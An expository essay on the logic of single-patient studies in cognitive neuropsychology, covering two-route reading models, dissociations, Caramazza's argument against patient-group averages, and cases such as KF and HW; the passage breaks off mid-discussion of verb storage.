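# Single-patient case studies in cognitive neuropsychology and what they show about normal systems

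## What a single-patient study is

Cognitive neuropsychology is a branch of cognitive psychology that studies people who have lost some mental ability, usually through a stroke, head injury or brain disease. Researchers use the pattern of what each person has lost and kept to work out how the same ability works in people without brain damage. Much of their evidence comes from single-patient studies, in which they test one person at great length and treat the results as evidence about normal minds. In 1986 the psychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued that, given certain assumptions, only studies of individual patients, not averages over groups, can support such conclusions. Researchers who study artificial neural networks now reason similarly when they disable part of a network and record what it can no longer do.

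### The aim

Researchers are looking for a functional architecture, which describes a mental ability as processing components and the connections between them. They usually draw it with a box for each store or process and an arrow for each path that information takes. The drawing doesn't show where in the brain any of this happens. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, Caramazza and Coltheart (2006) distinguish cognitive neuroscience, which studies the brain systems that support cognition, from cognitive neuropsychology, which studies people with impairments to learn about normal mental processes. Some researchers do both. Caramazza and Coltheart report no general agreement on whether facts about the brain limit what the architecture could be, or the other way round.

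Andy Ellis and Andy Young describe a patient known as EST in the opening chapter of their 1988 textbook, *What is Cognitive Neuropsychology?* Surgeons had removed a large tumour from the left side of his brain, and he could no longer find everyday words such as "piano", "spider" and "lamp", though he knew what the things were and what one does with them. His difficulty can be explained by damage to his left hemisphere or by damage to the mental processes that retrieve spoken words. Ellis and Young accept both explanations, but only the second belongs to cognitive neuropsychology. They hope that better explanations will lead to better therapies, but a study can answer its question about normal word-finding without helping EST.

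Explaining the patient and testing the theory go together in practice. Max Coltheart set out both aims for the field in 1984, in a passage quoted in *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010). One was to evaluate models of normal cognition by how well they explain the precise performance of people with disorders. The other was to say what has gone wrong in those people and what remains intact. If a model cannot plausibly break down in a way that produces a patient's pattern of performance, it has a problem, even if it fits healthy people well.

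### Reading aloud by two routes

The method is easiest to follow for reading single words aloud. A skilled reader of English can pronounce *yacht*, whose spelling is a poor guide to its sound, and also *ploon*, a made-up word that nobody has taught them. The two-route theory explains these abilities by two procedures that run in parallel.

In the first procedure, the lexical route, the reader recognizes a familiar written word as a whole by matching it to an entry in a mental store of spellings (the orthographic lexicon). That entry activates the matching entry in a store of spoken forms (the phonological lexicon), and the spoken form supplies the speech sounds. The second procedure, the non-lexical route, uses neither store. It converts graphemes to sounds by rule, working from left to right. A grapheme is any letter or group of letters that stands for one speech sound. *Thigh*, for example,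 has five letters but two graphemes, TH and IGH.

Researchers use three kinds of letter string to distinguish the routes. A regular word is pronounced according to the conversion rules, an irregular word is an exception to them, and a nonword is a pronounceable string with no entry in either store.

| Letter string | Lexical route alone | Non-lexical route alone |
|---|---|---|
| Regular word: *hint* | Correct | Correct |
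| Irregular word: *yacht* | Correct | Wrong: "yatched" |
| Nonword: *ploon* | Fails, or produces a similar word such as "spoon" | Correct |

In a healthy reader, both routes feed the same final stage, where the speech sounds build up. The routes agree on *hint* but conflict on *yacht*, and according to the theory, this conflict is why normal readers have extra difficulty with rare irregular words. Coltheart and colleagues turned the theory into a computer program, described in *DRC* (2001), and reported that many of the variables that speed up or slow down human readers have the same effect on the program.

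Suppose brain damage disables the lexical route and spares the other. The reader should still read regular words and nonwords correctly, because the conversion rules suffice for them, but should mispronounce irregular words by following those rules. Researchers call such a response a regularization error and the disorder surface dyslexia. Shillcock's lecture slides in *Cognitive Neuroscience of Language* give the scores of MP, a patient whom Bub and colleagues reported in 1985. MP read every nonword correctly but only 40% of irregular words, pronouncing *yacht* as "yatched" and *flood* as "flude". When asked about *stake*, MP described a piece of meat for the barbecue, as expected of someone who sounds a word out first and then works out its meaning from the sound.

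The 40% figure, like any score for reading irregular words, is hard to interpret without the list of words tested, because accuracy can depend on how common the words are. Behrmann and Bub (1992) reported that MP read 93% of common irregular words correctly and 73% of rare ones.

Damage to the non-lexical route should have the reverse effect. The reader should still be able to read familiar words of both kinds, because they are stored, but not nonwords. This pattern is called phonological dyslexia. Funnell's patient WB, reported in 1983 and also in Shillcock's slides, read 93 of 100 nouns aloud but only 2 of 20 nonwords. Many of WB's errors were real words that looked like the target, such as "comb" for *cobe* and "spoon" for *ploon*. WB could name a letter (*h* is "aitch") but could not give its sound, which the conversion rules require.

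Few patients show patterns as clear as those of MP and WB. Many people with surface dyslexia also make mistakes on regular words and nonwords. Not everyone accepts the two-route explanation, either. The review *Interpreting Developmental Surface Dyslexia within a Comorbidity Perspective* describes a long debate between two-route theorists and researchers who work on the "triangle model", a family of learning networks that link spelling, sound and meaning. The triangle-model researchers stress the continuity between regular words, irregular words and nonwords, while two-route theorists separate stored words from rules.

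### Terms for what a patient has lost

A functional lesion is a hypothesis about which component or connection of the functional architecture the damage has affected. It differs from the physical lesion, the damaged tissue that a brain scan reveals. "MP's lexical route does not work properly" is a rough statement of a functional lesion, because the route has several parts. Damage to the store of spellings, the store of spoken forms or the link between them can produce regularization errors. *Stress Assignment Errors in Surface Dyslexia*, a study of two Italian patients, mentions two tests that can tell these apart. In one, the patient judges whether a string such as *brane*, which sounds like a word but is not one, is a real word. In the other, the patient gives the meanings of homophones, words such as *stake* and *steak* that sound the same.

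A reader who has lost stored spellings should do badly on both, because they have only the sound to go by. According to *Multiple Types of Developmental Dyslexias in a Shallow Orthography*, such a reader can still understand a regular word by first sounding it out, but is liable to fail with an irregular one. A reader with damage to the store of spoken forms should recognize *yacht* on the page and know that it is a boat, but still say "yatched". That reader should also have trouble naming a picture of a yacht, since speaking draws on the same store. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* examines this link between reading errors and naming errors. Two people can therefore make the same mistake aloud but have different functional lesions, and identifying the lesion requires tasks that do not involve reading aloud.

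A dissociation is a pattern in which one patient fails one task and performs another normally, or at least much better. WB shows one between nonwords and familiar words. A double dissociation requires two patients with opposite patterns, as when MP reads nonwords but fails many irregular words, while WB reads familiar words but fails nonwords. Strictly, this comparison needs WB's score on irregular words alone, which should be about as good as the score on regular words if the lexical route is intact. A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. Difficulty cannot easily explain a double dissociation, because nonwords would have to be harder than irregular words for WB and easier for MP.

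The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation in 1955 for a question about brain areas. Davies points out that Teuber required the two patients to have damage in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists have dropped that condition because they want to draw conclusions about separate components, not separate locations.

An association is a pair of impairments that occur together. For example, surface dyslexia often accompanies semantic dementia, a progressive disease that destroys knowledge of what words mean. One explanation is that reading irregular words requires knowing their meanings. Another is that the two processes are unrelated but depend on neighbouring brain tissue, so the same disease damages both. A patient who has one impairment without the other is therefore very informative. *Semantic Dementia without Surface Dyslexia in Spanish* (Wilson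 and Martínez-Cuitiño, 2012) describes such a patient, M.B., who read irregular loan words correctly despite severe difficulty understanding them.

A syndrome is a clinical category defined by a set of symptoms, such as surface dyslexia or agrammatism (speech with little grammar). Patients with the same syndrome can differ a great deal. Shillcock contrasts two patients with surface dyslexia. One read slowly, made errors on regular words, irregular words and nonwords, and largely kept the meanings of words. The other read at normal speed, was accurate on nonwords and very accurate on regular words, and had lost most word meanings.

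### What the researchers do

A single-patient study consists of many tasks, each chosen because different functional lesions would lead to different results on it. A good example is the study of patient MM by Ferreres, Martinez Cuitiño and Olmedo, *Acquired Surface Alexia in Spanish* (2006) ("alexia" is another name for dyslexia after brain damage). They could not rely on the usual test because Spanish spelling is so regular that the conversion rules give the right pronunciation for nearly every word, so a reader with no lexical route can still score well. MM read words and nonwords with good accuracy and might have seemed unimpaired on that measure alone.

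In other tasks, however, MM read familiar words slowly and syllable by syllable, as if working out each one for the first time. In a lexical decision task, where the patient says whether a string is a real word, MM performed well with ordinary words and nonwords but made errors on nonwords that sounded like real words. MM also confused homophones. The slow reading could have come from poor eyesight or general slowness, but poor eyesight does not explain why MM accepted nonwords that sounded like real words. Ferreres and colleagues concluded that MM had a disorder of the lexical route and depended too heavily on the other route.

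Results like these need two kinds of control to be usable. First, the regular and irregular words should match in length and in how common they are, or an apparent deficit with irregular words may actually be a deficit with rare words. Second, control subjects, who have no brain damage and are similar to the patient in age and schooling, should take the same tests. Healthy readers also misread some rare irregular words, so a patient's score of 85% might be normal or reflect a serious loss, depending on how the control subjects score.

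A clinical case report may describe the same person as a single-patient study, but doctors write it to help colleagues who may meet a similar patient. It records the history, symptoms, scans, diagnosis and outcome of treatment. Even a medically excellent report may not include any test that could distinguish one functional lesion from another.

In a group study, researchers select patients who share a diagnosis or a site of damage, give them the same tasks, and report the average. This design is often sensible for clinical and anatomical questions. Caramazza objects that an average over patients can support conclusions about the normal system only if all the patients have the same functional lesion. The mean nonword score of MP and WB, for example, is 55%, but neither patient's own score is close to that.

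### From the diagram-makers to a journal

The idea of inferring normal mental organization from damage dates from the second half of the nineteenth century. Neurologists such as Carl Wernicke, Ludwig Lichtheim and Henry Charlton Bastian observed that language broke down in different ways in different patients, and they drew diagrams of the components that this seemed to imply. Their critics called them "the diagram-makers". They wanted the architecture and its place in the brain as well. In the account of Caramazza and Coltheart they did well with the first, since their diagrams resemble simplified versions of current ones, and failed with the second. That failure exposed the whole enterprise to attack, above all from the neurologist Henry Head in 1926. Behaviourism, which had little use for unobservable mental processes, was meanwhile taking over psychology, and the approach all but disappeared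 for half a century. (Coltheart has long doubted that facts about the mind constrain theories of the brain, and this version of the history suits him.)

The revival began with a 1966 study by John Marshall and Freda Newcombe of GR, a man with a missile injury to the left side of the brain, who read *daughter* as "sister" and *guilty* as "hangman". Theories of the time held that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. GR's errors resembled the printed words in meaning but not in sound, so he had evidently understood something of the words without first turning them into sound. Davies relates that when Newcombe first told Marshall about such errors, he replied that they were impossible and that she must be mistaken. In 1973 Marshall and Newcombe distinguished several types of acquired dyslexia, including surface dyslexia, and presented a diagram with two routes for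 reading.

In 1970, Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington reported on KF, a patient who could hardly repeat back two digits but learned new material normally. According to the leading model at the time, information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory, so KF's poor short-term memory should also have impaired learning.

The field then grew quickly. Researchers met at Oxford in 1979 for its first dedicated conference, on deep dyslexia, the type in which patients make errors of meaning like GR's. The journal *Cognitive Neuropsychology* began publication in 1984, and textbooks followed within a few years. By the mid-1980s, researchers had been drawing conclusions about all readers from individual patients for some twenty years, but few had explained what justified this. Caramazza tried to supply the missing premises in a 1986 paper.

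## Caramazza's argument, premise by premise

Caramazza set out the missing premises in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986). That June he presented the argument at a conference of specialists in aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The long title of his paper there begins *Theoretical and Methodological Considerations in Aphasia Research and Practice* and ends "only possible for single-patient studies".

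If Caramazza is right, every study that groups patients by the classical aphasia syndromes is worthless as evidence for or against a functional architecture, according to the abstract of a project funded by the US National Science Foundation and listed on the grants database Grantome.

His argument needs four letters. M is a model of the functional architecture. C stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as which words the subjects see and for how long. E is the performance that the researchers observe, and L is a patient's functional lesion. In outline, the argument runs like this:

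1. E supports M, in healthy people, if researchers can derive E from M and C.
2. All normal people share the same functional architecture for the ability in question (universality), so researchers may average the scores of healthy subjects.
3. A patient's cognitive system is the normal one with a local change (transparency). To derive a patient's E, researchers therefore need M, C and L.
4. Researchers do not know L beforehand. They have to infer it from E.
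5. The average of n patients can support M as an average of healthy subjects does only if L1 = L2 = ... = Ln (homogeneity).
6. Because of premise 4, researchers can find out whether the lesions are the same only by analysing each patient separately.
7. So a group average is either redundant, because the separate analyses have already done the work, or invalid, because nobody has shown that the lesions are the same.

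The 1986 paper names two assumptions, universality and transparency. Later summaries usually add fractionation and modularity, but they combine that paper with an earlier one, *The logic of neuropsychological research and the problem of patient classification* (1984). Fractionation is the assumption that damage can impair some components and spare others. Modularity is the assumption that the mind has separable components, and researchers disagree about how strong it must be. Caramazza and Coltheart report that Coltheart accepts the philosopher Jerry Fodor's demanding version, while Caramazza assumes only that the mind consists of parts. The argument needs at least this weaker assumption, because without parts there would be no L to look for.

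### Why patients differ from healthy subjects

Suppose forty students read words aloud from a screen and are slower, on average, with rare irregular words. A researcher can derive this result from the two-route theory and the word list. One student was tired and another was unusually quick, but the average evens out such differences. The average estimates something real because, by universality, all forty students have the same architecture.

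A healthy subject's score is f(M, C) plus random error. As the number of subjects grows, the errors cancel and the average approaches f(M, C), the value the model predicts. A patient's score is f(M, C, L) plus error, and the lesion L differs from patient to patient. The average of patients' scores therefore approaches the mean of many different predictions, and perhaps no single lesion would produce that mean.

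The average of MP's and WB's scores was close to neither patient's own score and could mislead. A researcher who saw only such averages might infer that a typical patient has two half-working routes, although MP's difficulty lay in one route and WB's in the other.

Caramazza later expressed the relation between the two systems as a formula, which his critics Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992) reproduce in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?* as M* = M + L. M* is a model of the damaged system, M is a model of the normal system, and L is the lesion. The plus sign is loose notation, since a lesion usually takes something away. The researcher infers M* from the patient's performance and then works back to M, which is difficult because L is also unknown and there is only one observation.

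### Redundant or invalid

In an ordinary experiment the researcher chooses the conditions and can repeat them, but a stroke is an experiment of nature, in which nobody chooses the lesion. A brain scan shows only the physical lesion, so the researcher can infer L only from the patient's performance on a range of tasks.

A researcher cannot assume that ten patients are homogeneous, meaning that they all have the same functional lesion. To check, the researcher has to give each patient the full set of tasks and work out each lesion, which amounts to doing ten single-patient studies. If the lesions turn out to be the same, any one of the ten studies already supports what the average would support, and if they differ, the average has no clear interpretation. Caramazza and McCloskey (1988) defended this position again in *The case for single-patient studies*, after the first critics had replied.

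Averaging patients who have the same lesion is not quite "redundant", because the average is more precise than one patient's score. Suppose ten such patients each answer 20 two-choice questions by guessing. One patient's score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, while the average of the ten has a standard error of about 3.5. But a single patient who answers 200 questions gives the same precision, without any assumptions about the other nine.

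Caramazza's claim that inferences from patient-group averages are invalid also has an exception. On a simple version of the two-route theory, no lesion can make a reader better at nonwords than at regular words, because the non-lexical route handles both. If a group's true average were higher for nonwords, at least one member would have to show the pattern the theory rules out. That would be evidence against the theory whatever lesions the members had, though the researcher would still want to identify the member who showed it.

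Caramazza assumes that healthy subjects share a cognitive architecture, but he does not assume this of patients. Nobody analyses healthy subjects one by one to check the assumption, and some critics doubt it. To justify treating the two groups differently, he has to appeal to what researchers already know about them. Strokes and injuries vary in size and location, and patients with the same diagnosis demonstrably fail different tasks. There was no comparable evidence that healthy readers of the same language had different architectures, or at least cognitive psychologists proceeded as if there were none.

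Caramazza and Coltheart argue that two patients are unlikely to have the same functional lesion, using a calculation that several researchers made in the 1980s. If a model has n components and m pathways between them, and damage can affect each one independently, there are 2^(m+n) possible patterns of impairment. With 10 components and 10 pathways, that is more than a million. They put the chance that two consecutive patients have the same pattern at 1 in 2^(m+n), and they compare patients to snowflakes, no two of which are likely to have the same shape.

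That last step is right only if all the patterns are equally common, which requires every part to be damaged in half of all patients. If each of the 20 parts is instead damaged in a tenth of patients, about one in 190 pairs of patients with some damage will match. Strokes also tend to damage neighbouring tissue together, which makes some combinations more common still, but damage comes in degrees, which makes exact matches rarer. The chance of a match is therefore small enough to make a homogeneous group of ten very hard to collect, though "infinitesimal", their word for it, is too strong.

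### Why a diagnosis does not help

The obvious reply is to select patients more carefully. Clinicians already sort people with aphasia into syndromes, and patients with the same syndrome might have the same functional lesion. Caramazza once worked on this assumption himself. In 1976 he and Edgar Zurif proposed that Broca's aphasia, a syndrome in which people speak slowly and with little grammar, has a single cause, damage to a syntactic system that people use both to build sentences and to understand them. Berndt and Caramazza developed a theory of the whole syndrome along these lines in *A redefinition of the syndrome of Broca's aphasia* (1980).

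The theory was good because it made a risky prediction. If one device does both jobs, someone who loses it should speak without grammar and also fail to understand sentences whose meaning depends on grammar. As Caramazza and Coltheart recount, researchers soon found that the two problems doubly dissociate. Some patients had agrammatic speech but understood such sentences, and others had the opposite pattern.

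Researchers could narrow the syndrome to agrammatic speech alone, but patients with agrammatic speech also differed from one another. Some had trouble with function words (*the*, *of*, *is*) but not with affixes (the *-ed* in *walked*), and others had the reverse pattern. A group of "agrammatic speakers" could contain both kinds of patient, so its average would not show whether the sentence-building system treats function words and affixes separately.

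Badecker and Caramazza (1985), in *On considerations of method and theory governing the use of clinical categories*, argued against using agrammatism as a category to select subjects for research on the normal language system. They called this "the case against agrammatism" in their subtitle, but they did not deny that people speak agrammatically.

A clinician diagnoses agrammatism from an audible symptom, such as missing grammatical words. Several functional lesions could produce this symptom, just as damage to either of two stores can make a reader say "yatched". One patient might be unable to plan a sentence's structure, while another might plan it correctly but fail to retrieve its grammatical words. Patients with the same diagnosis may therefore have different functional lesions (L).

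Suppose researchers tighten the criteria until only patients with the same L qualify. They must then determine each patient's L before admitting the patient to the group, so they still have to analyze each patient individually.

Caramazza and Coltheart leave some room for syndromes. Marshall and Newcombe were studying syndromes when they divided acquired dyslexia into types, and the division was useful. Researchers then found subtypes within those types, and kept subdividing until they were studying single symptoms. Caramazza and Coltheart accept small group studies as preliminary work in a new field. They also do not object to group studies that ask a different question, such as how a deficit correlates with behaviour or with the site of damage.

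### Ten patients and one average

In an invented example, a researcher selects ten patients with agrammatic speech and reads each one 40 sentences like "The boy whom the girl is chasing is tall". After each sentence, the patient chooses between two pictures, one in which the girl chases the boy and one in which the boy chases the girl. Only the grammar shows which picture matches the sentence, so a patient who cannot use grammar has to guess and should get about 20 right.

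Nine patients each get 20 out of 40 right, or 50%. The tenth gets 38, or 95%. The average is (9 × 50 + 95) / 10 = 54.5%.

Healthy people might score around 97%, so the group is clearly impaired. The researcher then tests whether the group does better than guessing. A t-test of the average against 50% gives t = 1.0 with nine degrees of freedom, which is far from significant. The researcher would naturally conclude that agrammatic patients perform at chance when they have to rely on grammar, which seems to strongly support a shared syntactic device.

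The tenth patient, however, was not guessing. The probability of getting 38 or more out of 40 by chance is less than one in a billion. This patient has agrammatic speech but nearly perfect comprehension of grammar, which should not happen if the theory is right. No one could detect this from the average, because five patients at 50% and five at 59% would also have given 54.5%.

A defender of the shared device could reply that the tenth patient's device may be intact, and that the damage affects a later stage needed only for speaking. One high comprehension score cannot exclude this. But if it is true, agrammatic speech has at least two causes. In that case, the claim that damage to the shared device explains the syndrome is false, the group was never homogeneous, and its average is no use to either side.

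Leaving out the tenth patient would not make the group homogeneous. The other nine have identical scores, but a patient can score 50% because they have lost syntax, forget the beginning of the sentence before the end, or misunderstand the task. Equal scores on one test are therefore weak evidence of equal lesions, and only further tests on each patient can distinguish these causes.

### Is the inference circular?

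Caramazza's fourth premise invites an objection to single-patient studies themselves. The researcher looks at the evidence E, picks whatever lesion L makes the model M fit E, and then concludes that E supports M. If the researcher may choose L freely, any model can be made to fit.

The objection is correct for a single score. Suppose we knew only that MP, the patient who said "yatched", had a low score on irregular words. That score would fit both a model in which the lexical route is damaged and one in which a centre for irregular words is damaged, so it would give no reason to prefer either model.

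The theory can be tested when there are more results than the researcher used to find L. If MP's lexical route is damaged, as the low score suggests, the errors should follow the conversion rules, nonwords should be easy, and MP should work out the meaning of *stake* from its sound. Each of these predictions could have been wrong. The project listed on Grantome approaches Caramazza's claim through the philosopher Clark Glymour's account of evidence. Glymour calls this kind of reasoning "bootstrapping". A researcher uses part of the data, together with the theory, to work out an unknown quantity, and then tests the theory on data that could contradict it. Astronomers do this when they calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbit of one moon and use it to predict the orbit of another. Both steps rely on the law of gravity, but the prediction for the second moon could still have been wrong.

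How much protection this gives depends on how many patterns a model excludes. If regular words, irregular words and nonwords are each scored as pass or fail, there are eight possible patterns. If damage either destroys a route or leaves it intact, the two-route theory allows only four of them: the reader passes everything, fails only irregular words, fails only nonwords, or fails everything. No choice of L produces a reader who fails regular words but passes the other two kinds. A single patient who reliably did that would count against the theory. Similarly, Caramazza and Coltheart say that one four-sided snow crystal would refute the theory that snow crystals have 3, 6 or 12 sides.

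Partial damage weakens the test, because a reader with two half-working routes might pass regular words, which either route can handle, and fail both other kinds. Adding parts to the model also weakens the test. A model with m + n parts allows up to 2^(m+n) all-or-none lesions, while k tasks scored as pass or fail have 2^k possible patterns. If k is larger than m + n, no lesion can produce some of the patterns, but if k is smaller, the model may be able to fit any pattern. The large number of possible lesions makes patients unique, but it also gives the theorist many lesions to choose from, so testing a detailed model takes a very long list of tasks.

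A researcher who writes the theory as a computer program must specify which part to damage and by how much, and can then test whether the program makes the same errors as the patient. Caramazza and Coltheart count a successful match as further support for the theory. The match is stronger evidence if it includes results the researcher did not use to set the damage.

Kosslyn and Intriligator accept that patients' results can constrain theories, but doubt that such results alone can reveal the normal architecture. Caramazza had pointed out that data never determine a single theory in any science. They reply that the problem is worse in some sciences than in others. In parts of physics it is hard to think of even one plausible rival explanation, whereas in cognitive neuropsychology it is easy to think of many. The choice of measure also matters, because a patient who answers everything correctly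 but takes ten times as long as normal will seem unimpaired to a researcher who counts only errors.

Their own example is RV, a patient with damage to the left frontal lobe. RV compared shapes made by filling in cells of a four-by-five grid, and took longer when the shapes were more complex. Control subjects did not. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the lines inside the grid. A tempting functional lesion is damage to a component that registers visual features such as lines and corners, because the grid lines would overload that component.

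Two further results contradicted that explanation. RV was no faster overall without the grid lines. And when the researchers scattered random marks over shapes without a grid, complexity still made no difference, although the extra marks should have overloaded the component too. Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest instead that damage had slowed the system that encodes shapes, so RV relied on an intact system that encodes locations and took longer when there were more filled cells to locate. They use the case to argue that damage upsets the balance of a whole system, which challenges transparency. But the case also shows that researchers can find out that a proposed functional lesion is wrong even when it fits the first results, as the first L did.

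### Generalizing from one patient

Most psychologists learn to distrust samples of one. Researchers can learn little about an electorate by polling one voter, so why should they be able to learn anything about readers in general by studying one patient?

Caramazza answers that the researcher is drawing a conclusion about the normal reading system, not about other patients. WB could read familiar words but hardly any nonwords. From this, the researcher uses transparency to infer something about WB's reading system before the damage, then universality to extend that conclusion to everyone's reading system. We learn nothing from WB's case about how many people have phonological dyslexia or what the next patient will be like. A larger sample would help to describe patients, but a group study that draws conclusions about normal reading still depends on both assumptions.

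The patient might have been unusual before the injury. If someone had learned to read in a strange way, for example, a researcher would mistake this private method for the normal architecture. Universality excludes this possibility by assumption, but the assumption may be false for this patient. Averaging results across patients would dilute the unusual patient's results without identifying anyone as unusual. A better safeguard is that M must also explain results from other patients and healthy people. If one patient's results conflict with everything else, researchers have a reason to look into the patient's history, though they should not dismiss the results merely because they are inconvenient.

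Caramazza accepts that researchers can't replicate a single-patient study under controlled conditions, because they can't give a second person the same lesion. They can retest the same patient, and usually do, which shows whether a score is stable if the patient isn't recovering or getting worse. They can also test the same theory, M, on new patients, though neither the lesion nor the result will be the same.

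This answer is reasonable for a theory that draws on many patients, but weaker for a surprising claim that depends on a single patient. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients*, the researcher Marc Himmelbach names selective reporting and the tidying of ambiguous results as the main problem with single cases. He says that every method has this problem, but that another laboratory is very unlikely to find a patient similar enough to check the original finding. Retesting by the same team doesn't help much if that team decides which results to publish.

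### What the argument takes on trust

Caramazza's argument depends mainly on universality and transparency, and he does not claim to have proved either. Caramazza and Coltheart say that without universality, neither cognitive neuropsychology nor the rest of cognitive psychology is possible. This is a fair reply to a psychologist who averages healthy subjects and objects to single-patient studies, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true. They also limit the assumption to the absence of *qualitative* variation, so one healthy reader may be faster or know more words than another without violating it.

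In Caramazza's definition of transparency, the patient's system is "fundamentally the same" as a normal one except for a "local" modification. "Fundamentally" allows some compensation. A patient who sounds out familiar words because the lexical route has failed is using a normal route more than usual, and a researcher can include this in the explanation. If the patient's brain has built a new way of reading since the injury, M + L no longer describes the patient's system. Kosslyn and Intriligator note that Caramazza thinks such reorganization would rule out inferences from patients to normal systems, and they cite evidence that brains sometimes reorganize after damage.

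Transparency matters even when a researcher only wants to refute a theory. Suppose a patient shows a pattern that no lesion to M could produce. Either M is wrong, or the patient's system has reorganized and is no longer M with a local change, and we cannot tell which from the pattern alone. A theorist could therefore defend M against any such pattern by blaming reorganization. Kosslyn and Intriligator hold that researchers need neither fractionation nor transparency if they use patients only to constrain theories. This seems too generous, because a mechanism that developed after the damage does not directly constrain theories of the original one.

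By 1992 Caramazza was defending the whole approach on practical grounds. In the passages that Kosslyn and Intriligator quote, he says that logic alone cannot settle whether researchers may infer normal cognition from brain damage. He calls the justification "strictly pragmatic", meaning that researchers may make the inference if it leads to significant insight. Kosslyn and Intriligator answer that very few insights have come from patients alone, and that without explicit computational models or links to the brain it is hard to tell what would count as progress.

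## Cases from memory, word production and reading

A pragmatic defence of single-patient studies depends on what actual cases have taught. Researchers drew a different kind of conclusion from each of the cases below, and every case has serious rival explanations.

### KF and the route into long-term memory

By the late 1960s many psychologists divided memory into a temporary store and a durable one. *Fractionation of human memory* describes the most influential version, Atkinson and Shiffrin's 1968 model, which others called the "modal model" because it was so typical. In it, information goes from brief sensory stores into a short-term store of limited capacity, and then into long-term memory.

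People with amnesia fitted the model well. They can repeat a string of digits normally but cannot retain new information, as expected if damage affected long-term memory or the path into it. The opposite pattern, poor digit repetition with normal retention of new information, should be impossible under the model.

KF, the patient who could hardly repeat two digits, had this supposedly impossible pattern. Shallice and Warrington (1970) used his case against the model in *Independent functioning of verbal memory stores*, having already reported a long series of tests in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969). At 28, eleven years after fracturing the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident, KF understood speech well and remembered everyday events, but his speech was halting and he could reliably repeat only one item. The table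 gives the number of digit strings, out of 20, that he repeated without error.

| Digits in the string | Heard, then spoken | Heard, then pointed to | Seen, then spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

To check whether KF might have misheard the digits in the repetition test, Warrington and Shallice read him lists of 20 digits at the same rate, one per second, and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular digit. He detected all 20 targets in four lists. He also detected 28 of 30 words when he had to tap for any country, colour or animal, which he could not have done without understanding each word.

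Two results count against the other ordinary explanation, trouble with speaking. KF did no better overall when he could point to the digits on a card. If he repeated each of three digits separately as it came, he could then say the whole string correctly in 17 of 20 attempts, so he was able to pronounce three digits in a row.

His learning was normal. He scored 14.5 on a standard test with ten pairs of words, while people in their twenties averaged 15.7 with a standard deviation of 2.8. Six hours later he recalled nine of the ten pairs at the first attempt. He needed seven attempts to learn a spoken list of ten common words, while healthy people needed nine on average. Two months later he still knew seven of the words.

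Warrington and Shallice proposed that KF's functional lesion was a severe loss of capacity in the short-term store for spoken words. Their proposal also explained why KF repeated only 8 of 30 pairs of digits correctly at two digits per second, but 29 of 30 at one digit every two seconds. In healthy people, slower presentation improves recall from long-term memory but not from the short-term store, so KF was probably using long-term memory to do a short-term memory task.

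KF still had a small short-term store, so a defender of the modal model could argue that the ten words may have passed through it one at a time. That would make the size of the store nearly irrelevant to learning, and the defender would have to explain why such a severe loss did not measurably slow KF's learning.

A better rival explanation is that KF's store for spoken words was damaged, but that people have more than one short-term store. KF remembered digits better when he saw them than when he heard them, even when they appeared for only a quarter of a second and he had to wait two seconds before answering. Healthy people remember digits better when they hear them. Warrington and Shallice therefore suggested a separate visual short-term store.

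Baddeley and Hitch (1974), in *Working Memory*, later replaced the single short-term store with a working-memory system. In the later version that Hanley and Young (2018) describe, separate buffers hold verbal and visuo-spatial material. KF heard the ten words he learned, so a visual store is not an obvious alternative route for them, but a store for meanings could be. Howard and Nickels (2005), in *Separating input and output phonology*, found evidence for separate short-term stores for sound and meaning. KF's case is therefore good evidence that spoken words can reach long-term memory without passing through one particular short-term store, but it does not show that they can do so without any temporary store.

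Even "the short-term store" may be too simple a name for what KF had lost. Healthy people who recall a list in any order do especially well with the last few words, and psychologists attributed this recency effect to the same store as digit span. Patients like KF have a reduced recency effect. But *Looking back to go forward* (Cubelli and Della Sala, 2017) lists a double dissociation between span and recency among the unexpected discoveries from single cases. If either can be impaired without the other, they do not both measure the capacity of a single store.

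Like KF, a patient called JB had a short digit span, averaging 3.4, and normal verbal long-term memory. She spoke almost normally, whereas KF had other language problems and a verbal IQ of 79. Her span stayed short for decades after surgeons removed a tumour from the left side of her brain. According to Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues (2017), in *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?*, the main current disagreement is over which mental component was damaged. They say it was a store for the sounds of words. Buchsbaum and D'Esposito think there is no such store, and that patients like JB have damage to an interface between hearing speech and producing it.

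Paulesu and colleagues scanned JB's brain while she judged which letter names rhymed with "B". They found no activity in the damaged region usually associated with the store, but strong activity in Broca's area, which healthy people use for the same task. This suggests that her remaining abilities relied on normal brain areas. The result cannot show whether the damage affected a store or an interface, because both theories locate it in roughly the same place, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The argument against the modal model holds on either theory, because JB and KF could barely retain spoken words for a few seconds and still learned them.

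### HW and SJD and the storage of verbs

To name a picture, a person must use its meaning to find an entry in a store of spoken forms or, when writing, a store of spellings. By 1990, several patients had shown more trouble with verbs than with nouns, or the reverse, but it was unclear which part of the system distinguishes the two. The distinction could be part of word meanings, or it could be grammatical information, recorded either once for both speech and writing or separately in each store.

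Caramazza and Hillis (1991), in *Lexical organization of nouns and verbs in the brain*, studied two patients to decide between these possibilities. HW had trouble with verbs when naming pictures and reading aloud, but not when writing. SJD had trouble with verbs when writing picture names and spelling words to dictation, but not when speaking. HW also had some trouble with nouns. Shown 30 actions and 30 objects whose names matched in length and in how common they were, HW named 20% of the actions and 53% of the objects aloud.

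Some English words are both nouns and verbs, which allowed a stricter comparison. HW could read *crack* aloud in a sentence about a crack in a mirror but not in one about cracking nuts. The noun and verb sound identical, so trouble with pronunciation can't explain the difference. Daniele et al. (1994) cite the patients' results with such words as evidence that the deficit affected verbs as a grammatical class, not particular word forms.

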